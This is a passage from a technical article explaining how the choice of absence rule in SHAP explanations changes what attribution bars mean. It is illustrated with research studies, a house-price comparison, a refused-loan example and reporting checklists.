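| A bar of zero | The model doesn't use the feature | Fixed baseline, if the value equals the reference; marginal, if differences from the background rows cancel out |
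| A bar on a feature | The model uses the feature | Conditional, causal, path-dependent TreeSHAP |
| Two large opposite bars | Two strong influences conflict in this case | Fixed baseline and marginal, through off-data inputs; conditional, if correlated features have an unusual combination of values |
| A longer bar than in another chart | The feature matters more here | Any rule, if the charts have different base values |

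Opposite bars are hard to interpret because they can come from either an impossible input, like the earlier marginal bars of +300 and −250, or an unusual combination of correlated values, like the conditional bars of −8 and +8. Recomputing the chart under the other rule helps to tell these causes apart, because in both examples the conflict then disappears.

Charts with different base values compare the input with different reference points, so a feature's bar can be positive in one chart and negative in another. Before an analyst concludes that two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both charts explain the same output, such as a probability, and use the same features. They then recommend comparing the absence rules and references, and estimating how much of the difference is approximation error.

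### A used feature with a bar of zero in every row

Scientists often average each feature's absolute attributions over a data set and drop the features with small averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this can be unsafe under the marginal rule, because a feature can have an attribution of zero in every real row even though the model's predictions for those rows depend on it.

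In a small example, the data contain four kinds of row in equal numbers, and the model is f = 10A(1 − 4|B|).

| A | B | Output | Attribution of A | Attribution of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| −1 | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In real rows the output is 10A, but every bar for A is zero. In the first row, if only A = 1 is known, the marginal rule draws B from the data. Half the time B is 0 and the output is 10. Otherwise B is 1 or −1 and the output is −30, which no real row has. The average is −10, so learning A first lowers the output by 10 from the base value of 0. Learning A after B raises it by 10, and the two changes cancel. Someone who dropped A would be left with B, which is 0 both when the output is 10 and when it is −10.

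Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column separately before running SHAP, then explaining the shuffled rows. In this example, a quarter of the shuffled rows have nonzero values for both features. A's attribution in those rows is −20 or +20, so its average size rises from 0 to 5. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature is safe to drop if its average attribution size on the shuffled data is small, and that this holds for Kernel SHAP even when it approximates the attributions badly. The test is conservative, since it also keeps features that matter only for impossible rows.

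### A bar is not a slope

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 23 data scientists use SHAP plots to explore data on Titanic passengers. One expert was "not sure if minus 0.86 is actually a slope". Even in a linear model under the marginal rule, the bar shows the slope multiplied by the feature's distance from its mean, not the slope itself.

The 11 novices answered 81% of ten questions about the data and model correctly, and the 12 experts answered 74%. The difference is weak evidence that novices read the plots better, because the groups were so small. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7. Two novices drew opposite conclusions from the SHAP plots about whether men or women were more likely to survive.

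*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who uses SHAP with a model of heart disease. The age bar is −0.22 for a patient aged 43 and zero for another aged 53. The doctor may conclude that the first patient's predicted risk would be higher if the patient were older. That conclusion is safe only if the model is additive, meaning it adds up a separate effect for each feature. In one of the paper's plots, the age bars of similar patients rose with age while the patient's own predicted risk fell.

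An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose age and angina (a type of chest pain) are independent, and old age raises a model's risk score by 30 points in patients without angina but lowers it by 10 points in the 10% who have it. Over all patients, old age raises the score by an average of 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 10 = 26 points. For a patient with angina, the age bar is ½ × 26 + ½ × (−10) = 8 points higher in old age than in youth, even though the prediction is 10 points lower, because the angina bar is 18 points lower. The marginal and conditional rules agree here because the features are independent, so switching between them would not prevent the misreading.

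### Eight rules in front of fraud analysts

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether the absence rule matters to people who make decisions with the charts. They recorded 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five data sets covering health risks in pregnancy, German loan applications, incomes, home-equity credit and real card payments.

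The interface showed the model's score, the four longest bars, short reasons derived from the bars, and the data for the case. Only the rule behind the bars changed, in random order and without the participants' knowledge. Some cases came with no explanation. For each case, participants decided whether it was a risk and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong. They also rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

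Six of the eight rules have appeared above: zero and mean baselines, uniform, marginal, product of marginals and conditional. The counterfactual rule takes values for absent features from altered versions of the case that get a different prediction. The filtered rule draws them from background rows whose predictions fall in a chosen range.

| Absence rule | Accuracy | "Clear" rating | Higher confidence |
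|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Mean baseline | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Product of marginals | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Filtered | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

The numbers are odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, they compare each rule with no explanation. For clarity, they compare each rule with the average over all explained cases, because participants can't rate the clarity of an explanation they weren't shown. If participants rated 75% of explanations clear on average, a ratio of 0.57 would correspond to 63% and a ratio of 1.52 to 82%.

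No rule reliably improved accuracy, but the standard errors for accuracy were between 0.14 and 0.23, so the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Confidence rose, most of all under the conditional rule. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues reasonably worry about automation bias, in which people rely on a system more than it deserves, but the results don't show that the bars made participants accept more wrong predictions. The rise in confidence was also less consistent than they say, because the increases under the uniform and marginal rules were within the margin of error.

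Participants found the product-of-marginals rule clearest, although it breaks every relation between an absent feature and the others. A chart can therefore be clear without being realistic. Good scores in automatic tests did not predict clarity. The zero baseline did best in a deletion test but received the worst clarity rating.

To save time, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues estimated the bars with a neural network. Its top feature matched that of a slower reference calculation in 80% to 90% of cases for most rules, but in only 63% for the conditional rule and 53% for the counterfactual rule. For these two rules, it is hard to accept the researchers' claim that the differences in their results come from the rules and not from approximation. These two rules also raised confidence the most.

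The study also can't show how people read a bar of zero, because participants saw only the four longest bars. Participants judged whether an explanation was clear but didn't have to say what the bars meant, so they could have misread a chart they found clear. Few participants were professionals, and the study covers only tabular risk data. It left out the causal rule and conditional methods that need a generative model, because they are too slow for live fraud checks.

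### One home, seven ways to remove its features

*From Abstract to Actionable* (Xu, Chau and Burden, 2025) compared seven ways of removing features, using models of house prices, polymers and HIV drugs. The house-price model used sales in King County, Washington. For a home of 1,360 square feet, size had an attribution of −$97,000 under the marginal rule and −$316,000 under the conditional rule. The conditional calculation used only 100 coalitions and 100 training rows, so part of the gap may be estimation error.

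Xu and colleagues compared the methods without their base values. They took random pairs of homes and divided the difference between the two homes' bars for size by the difference in their sizes, which gives a price per square foot.

| Method | Average dollars per square foot |
|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 95 |
| Mean baseline | 149 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | 158 |
| Uniform | 170 |
| Marginal, 100 background rows | 172 |
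| Conditional | 234 |
| Marginal, 10 cluster averages | 260 |

Two of the methods follow the marginal rule, yet replacing 100 background rows with 10 cluster averages changed the result more than switching to the conditional rule did. Reporting only "marginal" therefore omits the choice of background data, which matters. Such details are easily lost, even in the paper itself. Its methods section describes the mean baseline as a median, and its "uniform" method uses 100 rows from the training data instead of even draws over each feature's range.

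Xu and colleagues used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution, and found that every method differed significantly from the marginal one. But the test does not measure how large a difference is. For example, the uniform and marginal averages were only $2 apart, yet the p-value was about 3 × 10⁻²⁶.

They prefer their own method, Pairwise Shapley, which compares a home with one similar home, as an estate agent would. It is a fixed-baseline rule with a new reference for each case. In one chart, having 430 square feet less than the comparable home lowered the predicted price by $27,000, and less traffic noise raised it by $38,000. Most readers can understand such a comparison without knowing about background data.

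Pairwise Shapley came out ahead in three further tests:

- **Expected direction:** how often size and building quality raised the price and traffic noise lowered it.
- **Equal values:** how often a feature got no credit for a difference between two homes that shared its value.
- **One change:** whether the size bar changed by as much as the prediction when only the size changed, by up to 250 square feet, in 500 homes.

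The last two results follow from the definition of the fixed-baseline rule. If two homes differ only in size, size must get the whole difference. Under the marginal rule, other bars may change too, as the angina bar did above. The direction test also counted equal values with zero credit as successes. These results confirm that the method has the properties its designers wanted, but they are not independent evidence that its charts are more accurate.

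Xu and colleagues' three ways of choosing the comparable home gave significantly different results in two of the three comparisons between them (p-values of about 0.0004 and 0.0002), although they write that no difference was significant. The averages were close, though, all between $189 and $191 per square foot. The method took 0.08 seconds per home, the same as a zero baseline, while the marginal rule took 1.83 seconds. Xu and colleagues did not test whether readers understood the charts better.

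### A procedure for choosing

1. **State the question.** Write down who will read the chart, what they want to know and what they want to compare the case with.
2. **Say what "unknown" means.** Decide whether an absent feature is a fact someone hasn't learned, a part removed from the input or a value typical of some group. Keep it separate from values that are missing from the data.
3. **List impossible inputs.** Look for columns that determine one another, categories split over several columns and values that cannot occur together. Group these columns or recalculate the dependent ones.
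4. **Pick the rule.** For tables, *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) repeats the usual advice: the marginal rule for questions about the model, the conditional rule for questions about the data.
5. **Recompute under a second rule.** First run each rule several times to see how much its results vary by chance.
6. **Report where signs or ranks change.** If they do, say which comparison produces which result.

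The repeated runs in step 5 matter because rankings can change even when the rule stays the same. In a test on diabetes data, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* compared pairs of runs that differed only in random seed. The top three features were the same in 77% of comparisons under the marginal rule and 84% under the conditional rule. A difference between two rules means little unless it is larger than this variation.

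### Applying it to a refused loan

A lender refuses anyone who scores below 650. Its model subtracts 4 points for each percentage point of the debt-to-income ratio and 15 for each late payment, and adds 2 for each year of credit history. An applicant with a ratio of 30%, three late payments and 7 years of history scores 620. Approved applicants average 20%, one late payment and 12 years, so their average score is 700.

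The applicant asks why the lender refused them and accepted others, so approved applicants are a suitable comparison. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) likewise compares a declined applicant with a reference point that the model would accept. The Shapley formula doesn't require this choice, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out, so the lender has to justify it.

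"Unknown" here means that the calculation withholds a value the lender has. A blank in the late-payments column instead means that the applicant has no credit file, so the blank stays in the data as an ordinary value.

The lender's table also contains debt and income, which determine the ratio, so the lender treats all three as one feature. *Conditional Weight of Evidence* similarly groups credit data into six blocks, which takes only 64 model calls per reference. But a block's attribution does not identify the field to name in a refusal letter. A large attribution for a credit card block, for example, may come from a high balance or a low limit. For the block containing debt, income and their ratio, the lender can find out more by recalculating the ratio from debt and income.

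The marginal rule suits this question. The US rules on refusal letters, discussed in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), require the reasons to "relate only to those factors actually scored". The conditional rule can credit a factor that the model never uses, so it is risky to take a letter's reasons from its bars.

As a check, the lender recomputes the chart under the conditional rule. Suppose that among approved applicants the debt ratio and the number of late payments are linearly related, with a correlation of 0.4 and standard deviations of 10 percentage points and one payment. Given only the three late payments, the expected ratio is then 28% instead of 20%, so late payments receive some of the attribution that had gone to the debt ratio. The lender also tries the marginal rule with all applicants as background. They average a ratio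 of 32.5%, 1.4 late payments and 11 years of history.

| Rule and comparison group | Base value | Debt ratio | Late payments | Credit history | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, approved applicants | 700 | −40 | −30 | −10 | 620 |
| Conditional, approved applicants | 700 | −27 | −43 | −10 | 620 |
| Marginal, all applicants | 642 | +10 | −24 | −8 | 620 |

Late payments and a short history lower the score in every row. The order of the two main reasons depends on the rule, and the sign of the debt ratio's contribution depends on the comparison group. The change of sign is more serious because comparing the applicant with all applicants, one of the two methods the US commentary describes as acceptable, would leave debt out of the letter even though a lower ratio would raise the score.

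A caption can state this briefly: "Approved applicants score 700 on average. Compared with them, you lost 40 points for your debt ratio, 30 for late payments and 10 for a short credit history. Late payments rank first if we also count what we can infer from them about debt. Your debt ratio is slightly better than the average applicant's, but most approved applicants have less debt." The last claim needs checking against the data, because an average of 20% does not guarantee that most approved applicants are below 30%.

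### Which rule suits which question

| Data and question | Suitable rule | Meaning of a positive bar |
|---|---|---|
| Table: why did the model give this score? | Marginal, with background rows from the group the reader has in mind | The value raised the output compared with that group's values |
| Table: why does this case differ from another? | Fixed baseline, with the other case as reference | Having this value instead of the other case's raised the output |
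| Table: which facts predict the outcome or reveal a sensitive feature? | Conditional | Knowing the value raises the expected output, even if the model doesn't use it |
| Table: what would changing a feature in the world do to the prediction? | Causal, with the assumed causes stated | Setting the value raises the expected output, partly through other features |
| Table with informative blanks | Marginal, with blanks kept in the background data | The value or blank raised the output compared with all cases |
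| Image: which regions support the label? | Hidden regions, with a model trained to handle them | Seeing the region raises the predicted probability |
| Text: which words or fields matter? | A mask that the model met in training, over whole words or fields | Reading the word or field raises the output |
| Time series: is the level unusual? | Training mean or background recordings | The reading raised the output compared with typical readings |
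| Time series: is the change unexpected? | Forecast or interpolation | The reading raised the output compared with what its neighbours suggest |
| DNA: which motifs matter? | Dinucleotide shuffles | The letter raised the output compared with a shuffled sequence |
| Molecule: does the type of atom matter? | Blank the atom's features | The atom's type raised the output |
| Molecule: does the atom's place in the structure matter too? | Delete the atom and its bonds | The atom's presence raised the output |

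All of these readings describe averages over coalitions, not how far the output would move if someone changed the feature in the case being explained.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey write that a study reports "an underdetermined quantity" if it gives a feature's Shapley value without stating the value function. They consider dependence on a baseline a flaw only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present their result as the only correct one. They propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use SHAP and similar methods.

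| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | The model, its training data and the exact number being explained, such as a probability or log-odds |
| 2. Features | What counts as one feature, any grouping, and any rescaling or clipping in the chart |
| 3. Reference | The baseline or background data, including the number of rows |
| 4. Value function | The absence rule |
| 5. Coalitions | How the method samples or calculates them |
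| 6. Axioms | Which formal properties hold under the chosen rule, and which don't |
| 7. Approximation | Sample sizes, random seeds and uncertainty |
| 8. Sanity check | Whether the attributions change when the model's parameters or training labels are randomised |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | At least one measure of each |
| 10. Known failures | Problems likely in this setting, such as correlated features |

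Items 3 and 4 would prevent most of the misreadings in this section. Many faithfulness tests also remove features, so item 9 should require reporting the test's absence rule too. The checklist doesn't require results under a second rule, so researchers could complete it without discovering that their main result changes sign under another rule.

Sarpong and Commey illustrate the checklist with a TreeSHAP analysis of credit risk. They list the marginal rule, 14 columns, 1,000 reference rows and a correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio. They also report no sampling error, because TreeSHAP calculates exactly. But the calculation is exact only for the chosen rows, and another 1,000 would give slightly different bars. The SHAP software may also use fewer rows than the analyst supplies, so the analyst should report how many it used.

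The checklist is for researchers, and a doctor or loan applicant would understand little of it. Günther and colleagues propose adding an "explanation card" to the chart that lists which conclusions are safe to draw. Their card for SHAP covers a patient and the 50 most similar patients. For each feature, it plots these patients' attributions with a fitted line. Two dotted lines mark the smallest and largest changes in the prediction when the feature is varied for every patient in the group. If the dotted lines are close together, the doctor can read the plot as an approximate effect of the feature. If they are far apart, the card includes a warning against this reading. In the angina example, a group that included patients with and without angina would have changes from −10 to +30, so the card would include the warning.

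Günther and colleagues suggest that such cards could help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to give professional users the information they need to interpret the output. The requirement applies from December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2028 to those built into regulated products. The standards for complying are still in preparation, so it is too early to say whether a card would be enough.
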